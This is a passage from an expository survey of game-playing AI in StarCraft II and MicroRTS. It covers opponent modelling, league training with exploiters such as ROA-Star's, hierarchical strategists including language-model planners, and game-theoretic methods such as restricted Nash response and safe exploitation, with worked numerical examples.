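The program would also need a fast and accurate way to predict the result of each action. In Go, this means placing a stone and removing any captured ones. In StarCraft II, the exact model is the game itself, which has to update the movements and fights of every unit on the map. Repeating this for thousands of possible futures while the real game continues would take a lot of computation. A learned model could be faster, but its errors might accumulate over hundreds of actions.

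Even an exact simulator needs a starting position, and fog of war hides much of it. The searcher would have to guess which buildings and units the opponent has, then run simulations from many such guesses. It would also have to consider what the opponent knows, because hidden attack towers are worth more against an opponent who rarely scouts. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) notes that in games with hidden information, the value of a position also depends on the strategies the players used to reach it.

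A program could avoid these problems by searching over a few whole plans, such as a rush or an early expansion, instead of individual actions. Brown and colleagues suggest that opponents' strategies in many complex games fall into a few groups, such as which of the three lanes to take in Dota 2. But a StarCraft program that searched over the known plans could still miss hidden towers, just as the poker method misses scissors in rock-paper-scissors when its designers leave that move out.

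### Search programs in MicroRTS

Search is easier to test in MicroRTS, a simplified RTS game played on a grid. The game has two types of building and four types of mobile unit, according to *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024). Players still act under time limits, but the game is simple enough for a program to simulate while playing.

One such program, Droplet, usually attacks early with workers and combines prewritten behaviour with Monte Carlo tree search. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) tested it against a network trained by reinforcement learning, which won 91% of its games against a collection of programs on one small map but had the most trouble with Droplet. Most of Droplet's wins came from destroying the network's first barracks, the building that produces soldiers, something other opponents rarely managed. The network then kept trying to build another until it ran out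 of resources. If the first barracks survived, the network usually won.

AlphaStar made a similar mistake in its loss to Serral. Droplet's result also suggests that a searching opponent can expose gaps in a trained network, although Droplet's prewritten attack may explain much of that result. *Gym-μRTS* also reports that training against search programs is considerably slower, which makes closing such gaps through practice slow.

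Search has not dominated recent MicroRTS competitions. The 2023 winner, RAISocketAI, was a network trained by reinforcement learning and then adapted to particular maps, according to *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026). TMA won in 2024, ranking first on the maps entrants could see in advance and also when the organizers added hidden ones. Another approach has a computer write a complete strategy as a short program before the match. *Choosing Well Your Opponents* (2023) reports average win rates of 76% and 66% for such strategies against COAC and Mayari, the winners of the two most recent competitions at the time. A program can therefore play MicroRTS very well without searching during the game, but these results measure general strength, and none comes from a match against an opponent trained to find the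 winner's weaknesses.

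## Training against more varied opponents and inferring the enemy's plan

An obvious remedy for an agent that loses to unfamiliar strategies is to train it against a wider range of them. The agent then also has to infer which strategy it is facing from what its scouts have seen. ROA-Star, which the Chinese company Tencent built in 2023, combined both ideas and was much harder to beat than a copy of AlphaStar. But its designers took the extra strategies from human games, so its results are better evidence about rare strategies than about ones nobody has tried.

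### Inferring a plan from what a scout sees

In the earlier game with three known strategies, rush beats economy, economy beats defence and defence beats rush. Suppose a player can now send a scout before choosing, and the scout finds few workers at the enemy base. This happens in 80% of games against a rush, because the opponent has spent its money on soldiers, but in only 5% of games against economy and 30% against defence. If the player considers all three plans equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each one:

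P(plan | sighting) = P(sighting | plan) P(plan) / Σ P(sighting | other plan) P(other plan)

where the sum covers all the known plans, including the one in question. The equal starting probabilities cancel out, which leaves:

- rush: 0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70
- economy: 0.05 / 1.15 ≈ 0.04
- defence: 0.30 / 1.15 ≈ 0.26

Defence beats a rush and loses to economy, so it now scores an average of (0.80 − 0.05) / 1.15 ≈ 0.65. A rush would score −0.22 and economy −0.43. When the scout finds plenty of workers instead, economy is the best choice, scoring 0.27. Against an opponent who uses the three plans equally often, a player who acts on the scout's reports gains about 0.42 a game, while the equilibrium mixture, which ignores the scout, breaks even.

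A network with memory can learn to infer an opponent's plan without a programmed rule. In training it plays randomly chosen opponents, and its inputs don't include the opponent's identity. The right move depends on the opponent, so training favours remembering whatever helps to tell opponents apart. The network's parameters can then stay fixed during a match while its memory changes and alters its choices.

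The agent fails against the fourth strategy, building hidden attack towers, which it has never faced. The opponent's workers have left the base to build the towers, so the scout again finds few there. The agent divides its belief among the three plans it knows, chooses defence and loses.

More scouting may not help. Suppose a second scout finds almost no soldiers, which happens in 5% of games against a rush, 90% against economy and 20% against defence. If the two sightings are independent for a given plan, the probabilities of rush, economy and defence become 28%, 31% and 41%. The best choice is now economy, which also loses to towers. The two sightings together have a probability of at most 6% under any known plan. A person might take this as a sign of something new, but Bayes' rule only gives the relative probabilities of the known plans.

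Training against towers often enough can correct the mistake. Suppose tower attacks produce the first sighting 90% of the time and make up a quarter of training games. The best response to that sighting is then a rush, which scores 0.32, compared with −0.07 for defence. But if tower attacks make up less than about 16% of training games, defence remains the better choice. An agent that has met a strategy in training can therefore still respond to an ambiguous clue as if it were facing a more common strategy.

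### One network for any mixture of opponents

In PSRO, the method of building up a list of policies described earlier, each new policy learns to beat one particular mixture of opponents. Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, trained a single network to respond to every mixture of the policies in its population. The network's policy has the form

π(a | o, σ)

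where a is the action, o is everything the agent has observed so far, and σ lists the probability of facing each known opponent. In some training games, the researchers drew σ at random and picked an opponent accordingly. They told the network σ but not which opponent it was facing. In the rest, the network learned to beat the equilibrium mixtures that PSRO would have chosen, which kept adding new strategies to the population.

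Liu and colleagues first tested the network on a five-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards to win points. Players saw who won each bid but not the opponent's card, and the game was small enough to calculate the exact probability that the agent was facing each possible opponent. To see what the agent had inferred, they trained a small extra network to guess the opponent's identity from the agent's memory, without letting this affect the agent's training. The guesses closely followed the exact probabilities. The agent had evidently learned to keep track of its opponent only because doing so won more points.

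Their second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around a grid, collect the three items and then compare their collections. Each player sees only a small area. An equilibrium player commits to one of eight policies before the game starts, while the adaptive agent can watch its opponent first. Against random mixtures of the eight policies, the adaptive agent did much better than the equilibrium player, even when it knew nothing about σ and treated all opponents as equally likely. In Goofspiel, where the first card already counts, an agent without that information did no better than the equilibrium mixture. Adapting during a game therefore helps more when a player can gather information before making commitments that are hard to undo.

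Liu and colleagues also tested the agent against opponents from a separately trained population. The agent's memory came to represent these opponents as similar to policies from its own population. This works when similar replies succeed against similar opponents, but in the example the agent would mistake a tower attack for a rush. The test opponents were also fairly familiar, since both populations had independently discovered the same three strategies, each of which collects only one kind of item. The agent struggled to identify opponents in the few long games.

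Agents are still commonly tested only on opponents similar to those they trained against. *StratFormer* (2026) describes an agent for games with hidden information. The agent first learns to predict its opponents while playing an equilibrium strategy, then learns to exploit them. It trained against 50 generated opponents and was tested against new ones from the same generator, made with different random seeds.

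### ROA-Star's exploiters

Huang and colleagues built ROA-Star to correct two faults they saw in AlphaStar. When they re-implemented AlphaStar, its exploiters found fewer and fewer weaknesses as the main agent improved. They also thought the main agent responded too slowly to what its opponent was building.

AlphaStar's exploiters could use any strategy, which left them a vast number to search. Most of ROA-Star's exploiters had to follow a particular human build order until their next restart. Huang and colleagues took the build orders from about 121,000 recorded games between Protoss players. They grouped similar ones and sampled equally from each group to get a set of 193, so that rare plans were represented as much as popular ones.

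At each restart, an exploiter took one of three roles. Half the time it became an "explorative" exploiter, with a build order from the 15% that the main agent reproduced least accurately. In 30% of restarts it became an "exploitative" exploiter, with a build order from the 10% that won the main agent the most games. An exploitative exploiter began as a copy of the main agent and trained only on that build order, to find weaknesses in how the main agent fought. In the remaining 20% of restarts, the exploiter played freely, as in AlphaStar.

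Unusual build orders are hard to learn. AlphaStar's agents earned extra reward according to how closely their whole build matched the target, so an agent could collect much of this reward by making the common units and leaving out the critical ones. Explorative exploiters earned reward for each correct item only up to their first mistake, and training pushed them towards the item they should have made at that point.

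After 400 million training steps in a test with six rarely used build orders, exploiters with AlphaStar's reward never made the last item in the sequence correctly. With the new method, exploiters that had got everything else right made the last item correctly in 50–80% of cases, depending on the build order. This helps with the problem, described earlier, that a learner never discovers how good an attack is because it cannot yet carry it out, although somebody still has to supply the plan.

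### Predicting what the fog hides

To improve ROA-Star's reactions, Huang and colleagues trained a separate network on human games to guess what the opponent had. Its first part, the encoder, condensed everything visible about the enemy into a short summary. The second part used this summary to predict how many of each unit and building the opponent owned, what technology it was researching, and whether important buildings stood outside its base. They then froze the encoder and fed its summary to the league agents alongside their usual observations.

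They tested the predictions on 3,000 human games, using a score that equals 1 when the network ranks every true possibility above every false one. The network scored 0.73 for research in progress and 0.75 for buildings outside the base, which can reveal a surprise attack such as a Cannon Rush.

The agents also received a reward for useful scouting. The size of the prediction error at time t is

H(t) = −Σ_i y_i log P_i

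where y_i is 1 if possibility i is true and 0 if it is not, and P_i is the probability that the network gives to i. Every 30 seconds, the agent's reward was

r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0)

where t_min is the moment in the following 30 seconds when the error was lowest. For example, suppose the opponent has a Dark Shrine but the network gives this a probability of only 10%. That contributes −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 to the error. If a scout then sees the building and the probability rises to 90%, the contribution falls to 0.11 and the agent earns about 2.20. The agent paid no penalty when the error grew, because opponents become harder to predict as a game goes on.

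This reward may have helped with the circular problem described earlier, in which an agent that cannot yet react to information has no reason to collect it. ROA-Star's agents received the reward for finding a building even before they had learned how to respond to it. In 2,000 games between an agent trained with the predictions and scouting reward and one trained without them, the first found new enemy buildings considerably sooner.

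### What the changes achieved

Huang and colleagues trained five versions of the system for five days each. They then played the main agents against one another, with 100 games per pairing, and recorded how each did against its worst opponent:

| Version | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar re-implementation | 6% |
| with exploiters following random build orders | 12% |
| with explorative and exploitative exploiters | 21% |
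| with opponent prediction and scouting reward, but AlphaStar's exploiters | 19% |
| ROA-Star, with the new exploiters, prediction and scouting reward | 50% |

The two sets of changes helped far more together than either did alone. One plausible reason is that scouting is more useful when opponents do different things, and an agent can make better use of varied practice when it knows which opponent it is facing. The difference between 19% and 21% is too small to show which set of changes helped more on its own.

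A second test used four opponents that each specialized in one chosen build order. The main agent's win rates without and with the prediction and scouting changes were:

| Opponent's plan | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| attack with Void Rays, a flying unit | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templar from a hidden shrine | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers that can teleport | 22% | 52% |
| attack with Disruptors | 48% | 58% |

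If each figure comes from 100 games, as in the other tests, only the Stalker result is clearly too large to be chance. Both agents usually opened the same way, but the one with predictions more often switched its first advanced building to suit the opponent. It built more Robotics Facilities against the Stalkers and more Photon Cannons against the Dark Templar. Spectators had looked for changes of plan like these in AlphaStar's games and seldom found them.

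Huang and colleagues also reduced the agents' internal activity to two dimensions and plotted it to see whether it differed between opponents. In ROA-Star's encoder, the activity for the four opponents overlapped three minutes into the game and had separated by six minutes, but in the AlphaStar copy it stayed mixed. The copy may still have held some information about its opponent, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a trained classifier, like the one Liu and colleagues used, would detect.

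In the ten-day comparison described earlier, ROA-Star's lowest win rate was 44% and the AlphaStar copy's was 1%. However, ROA-Star had trained against many of the opponents, including exploiters that specialized in rare build orders, and the copy had never played them. ROA-Star had never played the members of the copy's league either, but they were less varied. The comparison shows that ROA-Star's league covered more strategies. It is weaker evidence of how well either agent would play against strategies missing from both leagues.

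The copy was probably also much weaker than the real AlphaStar. Huang and colleagues report a rate of 11,000 steps a second. At that rate, the copy would have completed about 9.5 billion steps in ten days, or 5% of what each of AlphaStar's main agents processed. They gave both methods the same computing power, so the comparison is fair, but it does not measure ROA-Star against the agent that played on Battle.net. All their training and testing used one map and Protoss on both sides.

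#### Sixty games against professionals

Three professionals each played 20 games against the final ROA-Star, which had trained for 50 days. These games were a harder test of unfamiliar play. Each professional played two sets of ten games, a week apart, and could study replays during the breaks. Two of them chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a strategy that could keep beating ROA-Star, since it won at least half its games against each of them. But two of the three series ended 10–10 after ROA-Star had been ahead, so it must have lost most of the later games in both. The players were adapting from game to game, while ROA-Star was not. A longer series would show whether its win rate settled or kept falling.

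ROA-Star also played two best-of-three matches against herO, who was then ranked second among the world's Protoss professionals. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. Some of these wins may owe more to speed than to strategy, because ROA-Star could peak at several hundred actions a minute, though its average stayed below 240. In a video released with the paper, its scouting helps it spot and stop a professional's Cannon Rush, an attack that had troubled AlphaStar.

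### Other ways to make a league more varied

Three years earlier, another Tencent team (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) had tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. Their paper, *TStarBot-X*, reports that within a few days the main agent settled on one of two early Zerg attacks, and that the whole league used few types of unit. The team started some new exploiters from networks that each specialized in one of six human plans, such as attacking with flying Mutalisks or with workers. They also let exploiters continue from earlier ones that were slightly weaker than the main agent. The exploiters then used a wider range of units, and in week-long comparisons the main agent became stronger.

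Han and colleagues also wrote six rules for the main agent, mostly about what to build after seeing particular enemy units. One rule told it to make Overseers, which are flying detectors, after seeing Lurkers, which attack from underground. During training, a penalty pulled the network towards the prescribed action whenever a rule applied. The researchers explain that such a decision may come up only once in thousands of steps, so an agent needs an enormous number of games to learn it from wins and losses. In effect, they wrote by hand part of the "if I scout this, I do that" list that orthonormal said AlphaStar lacked.

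The finished agent made Overseers against Lurkers and ground-based Hydralisks against Mutalisks. Both responses match the rules, so they aren't evidence that the agent could have discovered them. The agent won 35 of 36 games against two Grandmasters and two players from Master, the league below, all playing Zerg. The only player to beat it said it was bad at multitasking, as spectators had said of AlphaStar.

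The same researchers counted the units in AlphaStar's games against people. When both sides played Zerg, AlphaStar made only four types of combat unit: Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens. This supports orthonormal's impression that it relied on a few solid builds, at least in that match-up.

Training against similar opponents causes problems on a smaller scale too. *SMAC-Hard* (2024) concerns a popular set of StarCraft battles used to test teams of learning agents. The standard opponents vary so little that agents learn to exploit their flaws rather than to fight well.

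#### What counts as a different strategy

To reward exploiters for being different, designers need a way to measure difference. Several earlier methods compared strategies by their results against the current opponents. In the example with the towers, suppose an economy player starts patrolling the land around its base without weakening the rest of its play. Its results against rush, economy and defence stay the same, so these methods count it as a duplicate, even though the patrol would catch a tower attack. They would also rate a player that surrenders at once as highly original, because its results are unlike any other player's.

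Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, prove that greater variety in results is neither necessary nor sufficient for a less exploitable population. They compare what the players do instead. Their version of PSRO chooses the new policy π that maximizes

u(π, σ) + λ min_π′ dist(π, π′)

where u is the average result against the opponent's current mixture σ, and the second term is the distance from π to the closest policy π′ that the player could make by mixing policies it already has. The number λ sets the value of being different. By this measure the patrol is new. So is surrendering, but its poor results count against it in the first term.

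The method found less exploitable strategies than the alternatives did in Leduc poker and in a game made from a table of results between 888 StarCraft II agents. In a version of Goofspiel too large for exploitability to be measured exactly, it won an average of 62% of its games against three other versions of PSRO. Yao and colleagues also prove that when their method can no longer add anything new, the population contains an equilibrium of the full game. The proof assumes that each training round finds the best available policy, so the method would still miss a tower attack if its learner could not carry one out. The StarCraft test is similarly limited, because players could only choose among the 888 agents and could not invent new ones.

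#### Using the main agent's own judgement

A league can also look for weaknesses faster. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, wanted league training to be practical for game studios, where designers may change a game every day. An ordinary exploiter may have to wait until the end of a game to learn whether its actions were good. Theirs receives a hint after every move:

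r = R − α γ max_a Q(s′, a)

R is the usual reward for winning or losing, s′ is the next position, and Q is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do if it takes action a from there. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and α controls the strength of the hint. The exploiter therefore gets more reward for reaching positions where the main agent's estimate of its own prospects is low. In noughts and crosses and Connect 4, this exploiter learned much faster than an ordinary one.

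The hint is only as accurate as the main agent's judgement, which is likely to be worst in unfamiliar positions. KataGo, for example, kept predicting a win until it was about to lose its ring of stones, so a strong hint would have steered its adversary away from the attack for most of the game. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates will be inaccurate, and kept α at 0.1 or less for their exploiter in these tests. Relying entirely on the opponent's evaluations failed in their Connect 4 experiment, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead and the learner ended with an average score of about −0.75. The method probably speeds up the search for weaknesses that the main agent can partly recognize, but may do little to find those it can't recognize at all.

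### Results from 2025 and 2026

An agent trained against varied opponents can still be easy to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player game in which researchers froze a league-trained agent and trained a challenger against it until the challenger stopped improving. The challenger succeeded about 94% of the time. The researchers still conclude that league training and PSRO can make agents more robust than the single-player model they started from. Huang and colleagues do not report a similar test for the finished ROA-Star, so it could be much easier to exploit than its results against existing agents suggest.

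Several recent StarCraft II projects use language models instead of larger leagues. *Adaptive Command* (2025) uses them to adjust an agent's policy during play, and *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) uses them to plan against a particular opponent. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), the agent proposes commands, receives a prediction of the state they would lead to, and can revise them before they take effect. It is instructed to keep the original commands unless they would lead to bad trades, and to add new ones if the prediction shows idle units or unspent resources. In one example, the predicted state lists the agent's own workers and buildings in detail, including a half-finished Barracks, but no enemy units or buildings, because none are in view. Such a prediction can reveal unspent resources, but not an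 attack that the opponent is preparing out of sight.

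## A separate strategist that chooses the plan during play

ROA-Star used a single network both to choose a plan and to carry it out. Another design splits these jobs between a strategist and an executor. The strategist periodically chooses a goal, such as adding workers or switching to long-range soldiers. The executor, usually a trained policy, then controls the individual units. The Brood War program that switched among 25 build orders worked roughly this way, except that people had written its build orders.

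A separate strategist could help against an unfamiliar opponent because it chooses among perhaps a few dozen plans instead of an astronomical number of unit actions, so it may need only a few games to learn which plan works. Changing the plan doesn't require retraining the executor. If training also makes the executor practise plans that currently lose, it is less likely to forget a counter that it no longer needs against its league opponents.

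A strategist cannot supply a counter that the executor never learned. If C is the set of commands the executor can follow and the opponent plays y, the best result from holding one command for a whole game is

max_{c ∈ C} v(π_c, y)

where π_c is the executor's play under command c. In the earlier example, only a rush beats hidden towers. If the executor can play economy and defence but cannot rush, the maximum is −1, however quickly the strategist spots the towers. Switching during the game may beat any single command, but every plan in the sequence still has to come from C.

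### An executor that follows orders

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* tests this design most directly, using the simplified game MicroRTS. Players train workers and three kinds of soldier. Light units generally counter ranged ones, ranged units counter heavy ones, and heavy units counter light ones, so the choice of army can decide a game.

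The strategist gives the executor four orders at once, covering the economy, the kinds of soldier to build, the army's posture (attack, defend, split or flank), and whether workers should stay at home or harass the enemy. These orders have 4, 6, 4 and 2 options respectively, giving 192 combinations. Each order has its own test of success. For example, an order for heavy units succeeds if the executor produces at least three new soldiers in time and at least 75% of them are heavy.

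Training rewarded the executor for playing well and, separately, for following orders. The researchers wanted every order to succeed at least 80% of the time, so they adjusted the weight λ_c on each order c as training went on:

λ_c ← λ_c + 0.01 (0.8 − ρ_c)

where ρ_c is a running average of the order's success rate. If the executor carried out an order only 60% of the time, the order's weight rose by 0.002 per update. The weight fell once success exceeded 80%, and always stayed between 0.05 and 1.

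#### How the strategist learns what to order

The strategist uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options whose value is uncertain. It works like this:

1. Summarize what the opponent has shown so far: whether it has a barracks, which soldiers it has built, how many workers it has, whether they attack, and how much time has passed. From earlier games, estimate the probability b(r) that this evidence comes from each training opponent r.
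2. For each combination of orders and each likely opponent, look up the number of wins W and other results L in similar situations, with older results counting for less.
3. Draw a possible win rate at random from the distribution Beta(W + 4m, L + 4(1 − m)), where m is an initial guess based on how well the four separate orders have done.
4. Average the draws over the opponents, weighting each by b(r).
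5. Among the combinations within 0.05 of the highest average, choose the one with the fewest trials in this situation. (Ordinary Thompson sampling would simply take the highest.)
6. After the game, divide the result among the combinations in proportion to how long each was active, and update the counts.

The Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and narrows as results accumulate. Suppose m is 0.5, one combination has two wins from two games, and another has 60 wins from 90. Their distributions have almost the same average, about 0.67 and 0.66, but the first is nearly four times as wide. Draws from the first will sometimes be very high, so the strategist will keep trying that combination until more results narrow its distribution.

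The strategist chooses the plan at the start of the game, about every 150 time steps, and whenever new evidence persists. After the opening, it normally changes at most one order at a time. It samples from its distributions only during training. In the test games, it uses the average of each distribution, and the counts stay fixed. It never receives the opponent's identity, so it treats an unfamiliar opponent as a mixture of familiar ones.

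### Better results, but not from adapting

The researchers compared this system with a "flat" agent that had no strategist. Both agents used the same basic network, practice opponents and kind of self-play league, and both trained for 240 million steps. Each played 100 games against each of twelve opponents. The table gives win rates without draws. Its last column gives the win rate for the same executor when it followed one fixed combination of orders, which the researchers had picked for that opponent in separate trial games.

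| Opponent | Met in training? | Flat agent | With strategist | Fixed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | no | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| obiBotKenobi | no | 55% | 97% | 100% |
| network released with *Gym-μRTS* | yes | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| TMA | yes | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| eight others | four of them | 96–100% | 96–100% | 95–100% |

The strategist system did far better than the flat agent against the two strongest held-out opponents. The flat agent already won at least 96% of its games against the other four, which left almost no room for improvement. The strategist system's slightly lower win rate against TMA could be due to chance. When the two systems played each other, the strategist system won 97 of 100 games.

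However, the fixed orders did about as well as the strategist, with no statistically significant difference against any opponent. The best single combination to use against every opponent, adding workers and building light units, scored an average of 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the best combination against each opponent. Even this small advantage disappeared when the researchers selected the combinations on half the games and scored them on the other half. Knowing the opponent barely helped on this map because light units were the best or nearly the best choice against every opponent but one.

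The strategist mostly varied only the economy, except against coacAI, a training opponent. It switched to ranged units in all 100 games against coacAI. This was the right choice, because with fixed orders ranged units scored 1.00 against coacAI, light units 0.73 and heavy units 0. The strategist can therefore find a counter when the executor has one and the evidence indicates a familiar opponent.

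The researchers attribute the improvement to training with commands rather than to adaptation. The flat agent varied its army more from one opponent to the next, but often chose badly. It built mostly ranged units against obiBotKenobi, although the command-trained executor scored only 0.11 with ranged units, compared with 0.97 with light units. It attacked with workers against TMA and won all 100 games, but lost 98 of 100 to RAISocketAI with the same approach. Practising with many different armies may have kept the command-trained executor from relying on such shortcuts.

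Even the orders picked specifically for RAISocketAI won only 47% of new games against it, so a strategist that recognized this opponent perfectly would probably still have lost about half the time with this executor.

#### Orders that changed nothing

Half the orders given to the executor were largely ineffective. To test them, the researchers froze the executor, changed one order in the middle of a game, and compared the result with a game where they gave a different order at the same stage. Orders about the economy and the type of soldier worked. In one set of games against coacAI, changing the order from light to heavy units turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses. But an order to attack did not move the army forward, and an order to harass did not send workers forward.

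The attack and harassment orders had both met their success tests 79% of the time in training. But the strategist could order an attack only once an army existed, when the test was often easy to meet. The executor often met the harassment test without being ordered to harass. A high success rate therefore did not show that the order caused the behaviour. The strategist's effective choices were the 24 combinations of economy and army, not all 192.

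The researchers tested both agents on only one of the three maps used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the design would work on other maps. They trained each agent only once, so luck in training could explain part of the difference. The players could see the whole map, so the strategist never had to decide whether to send a scout.

### Language models as strategists

A language model could be a useful strategist because its training text covers many games, so it might suggest a plan that no training opponent used. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a language model receives the state of a battle every five seconds and picks a strategy for a squad trained by reinforcement learning. Most experiments in RTS games have tested older models against built-in computer opponents.

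*Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* is the clearest case of a plan that depends on the opponent. The researchers used Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, in MicroRTS. They described strategies by six features, such as how many workers collect resources and which soldiers to build, and had the model write 50 strategies. They played 30 of these against one another and trained a small network on the 900 results to predict which of two strategies would win. During a game, the language model identifies the opponent's strategy every 200 steps. The program then searches all possible strategies for the one most likely to beat it, and the language model turns that strategy into a detailed plan.

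On a small map, the program won 90% of its games against the 30 familiar strategies and 95% against 20 unfamiliar ones, which the researchers suspect were weaker. Fixed strategies from the first group won an average of 53% against the second. This average doesn't show how the program compares with the best fixed strategy, which in the experiment with commands did as well as choosing a separate strategy for each opponent. All 50 strategies were also defined by the same six features, so none could include a tactic that those features couldn't describe.

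Changing plans during the game made little difference. When the program updated its strategy only between games, its average win rate fell from 92.5% to 90.3%. Removing the researchers' written tips for turning strategies into plans lowered the win rate to 55%. The program also played against earlier competition entries, including scripted and search programs. It did better than trained networks against four of these and slightly worse against two.

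*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the playing of StarCraft II between a planner, which writes commands such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor, which converts them into precise actions. Language models fill both roles, and others check their output. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 played one another and the game's built-in opponents, at the two highest difficulty levels where those opponents don't cheat. Removing the planner lowered Qwen2.5-7B's win rate at the harder of these levels from 55% to 40%, while further training on winning games raised it to 73%. The study measured wins, game length, use of resources and the share of valid actions, none of which shows whether the planner changed its plan because of the opponent.

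*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) describes EpicStar, which reuses actions from five games won by a program with hand-written rules. At each moment, EpicStar searches those games for positions similar to the current one, and from time to time a language model suggests other actions. Wu and Hu presented the work at a 2025 workshop before posting the paper in 2026, and their models range only from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

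The opponents were built-in Zerg players with five styles, including early rushes and air attacks. The harder level roughly matched Silver, the second-lowest human league. At that level, EpicStar won 12 of 40 games with GPT-4o-mini, and 7 of 40 when the researchers removed the model's own suggestions. The researchers prompt the model to infer the enemy's strategy and adjust to it, but the results do not separate the effect of these adjustments from that of other useful suggestions. Wu and Hu warn that a system like this may overfit to the opponents it faced while collecting memories, and that it needs a better way to detect when a memory no longer applies.

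In *Adaptive Command*, the language model changes the plan only when a human player gives a new instruction, so any adaptation to the opponent comes partly from the player.

#### Tests from 2026

In *STRATA*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to adapt between games of Red Alert. One model sets the strategy while two others handle production and combat. After each match, a fourth reviews it and writes lessons, which it revises as later games support or contradict them. The strategist can look up lessons that fit the current situation. In one fixed scenario, using the lessons raised the win rate from 30% to 100%, though repeated practice in one scenario doesn't test whether the system can cope with a new one. The system also learned different lessons from an opponent that rushed than from one that concentrated on defence.

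*RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using models that take images as well as text. They play Beyond All Reason, which pauses while the model generates a response, so slow answers do not put it at a disadvantage. In one task, the model must scout a fortified base to discover its defences, then choose suitable forces to attack it. The paper reports that state-of-the-art models struggle where people succeed, especially when the models have allies or several opponents. In the full games, all the other players are built-in programs at fixed levels of difficulty. An opponent that searches for the model's weaknesses, or pretends to follow one plan while preparing another, would be a harder test.

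### When the opponent is pretending

An opponent can partly control what an adaptive agent does. In the earlier three-strategy game of rush, economy and defence, suppose a player always counters the opponent's previous plan. The opponent rushes once, knowing that the player will defend next time, and then plays economy. The player responds by preparing a rush, so the opponent defends. Because the opponent can predict each counter, it wins every game after the first.

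The same can happen within a game if the opponent shows a scout one plan and then follows another. The MicroRTS strategist's weighted average gives it some protection when the evidence is ambiguous, but not against an opponent that deliberately imitates a familiar one. *Strategy-Augmented Planning* searches only for the highest predicted win rate against the strategy it has recognized, and does nothing to limit the loss if the opponent is pretending.

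#### Restricted Nash response

Restricted Nash response, a method developed for poker, balances exploiting the expected strategy against the danger of being wrong. Let τ be the strategy the player expects, and p the weight given to that expectation. The player assumes that the opponent uses τ with probability p and is otherwise free to choose the most damaging reply:

x = argmax_x [ p v(x, τ) + (1 − p) min_y v(x, y) ]

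With p = 0 this gives an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it gives a best response to τ. If the player expects a rush in the three-strategy game, the solution changes at p = 1/3 and p = 2/3:

| Weight on the expected rush | Player's mixture | Result if the opponent rushes | Worst possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | a third each | 0 | 0 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | rush 1/3, defence 2/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 |
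| above 2/3 | defence | +1 | −1 |

Restricted Nash response, the middle option, gets two-thirds of the possible gain. If the opponent fakes a rush and plays economy, it loses an average of 1/3, whereas always defending loses 1. It limits the damage from a feint but does not guarantee breaking even.

#### Safe exploitation

Safe exploitation does give that guarantee over a series of games. The player starts with an equilibrium strategy and later risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. If k_t is the amount available to risk in game t, the player chooses the mixture x_t that does best against the expected strategy, subject to

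min_y v(x_t, y) ≥ v\* − k_t

After seeing the opponent's choice y_t, the player updates the amount:

k_{t+1} = k_t + v(x_t, y_t) − v\*,  with k_1 = 0

Here v(x_t, y_t) is the average result of the player's mixture against that choice, so a lucky win does not count as a mistake by the opponent. The first condition keeps k from falling below 0, so the player's expected total is never less than an equilibrium strategy guarantees, even if the opponent was only pretending to make mistakes.

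In the three-strategy game, this method never allows exploitation. The equal mixture averages 0 against every choice, so the opponent cannot make a mistake and k stays at 0. In the game with hidden towers, the equilibrium gains 1/3 against an opponent who chooses economy, so after one such game the player has 1/3 to risk.

If the player expects economy again, the best choice is to rush two-thirds of the time and build towers the other third. This mixture beats economy every time and loses an average of 1/3 against a rush or a defence, its worst cases. If the first economy game was a feint, the player gives back exactly what the opponent lost by making it. If the opponent does prefer economy, k rises to 4/3 and the player can safely use any strategy in the next game.

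Both methods depend on knowing the worst possible result of each strategy. Nobody can calculate this for StarCraft, and an unfamiliar plan, such as hidden towers, could cause larger losses than either method allows for.
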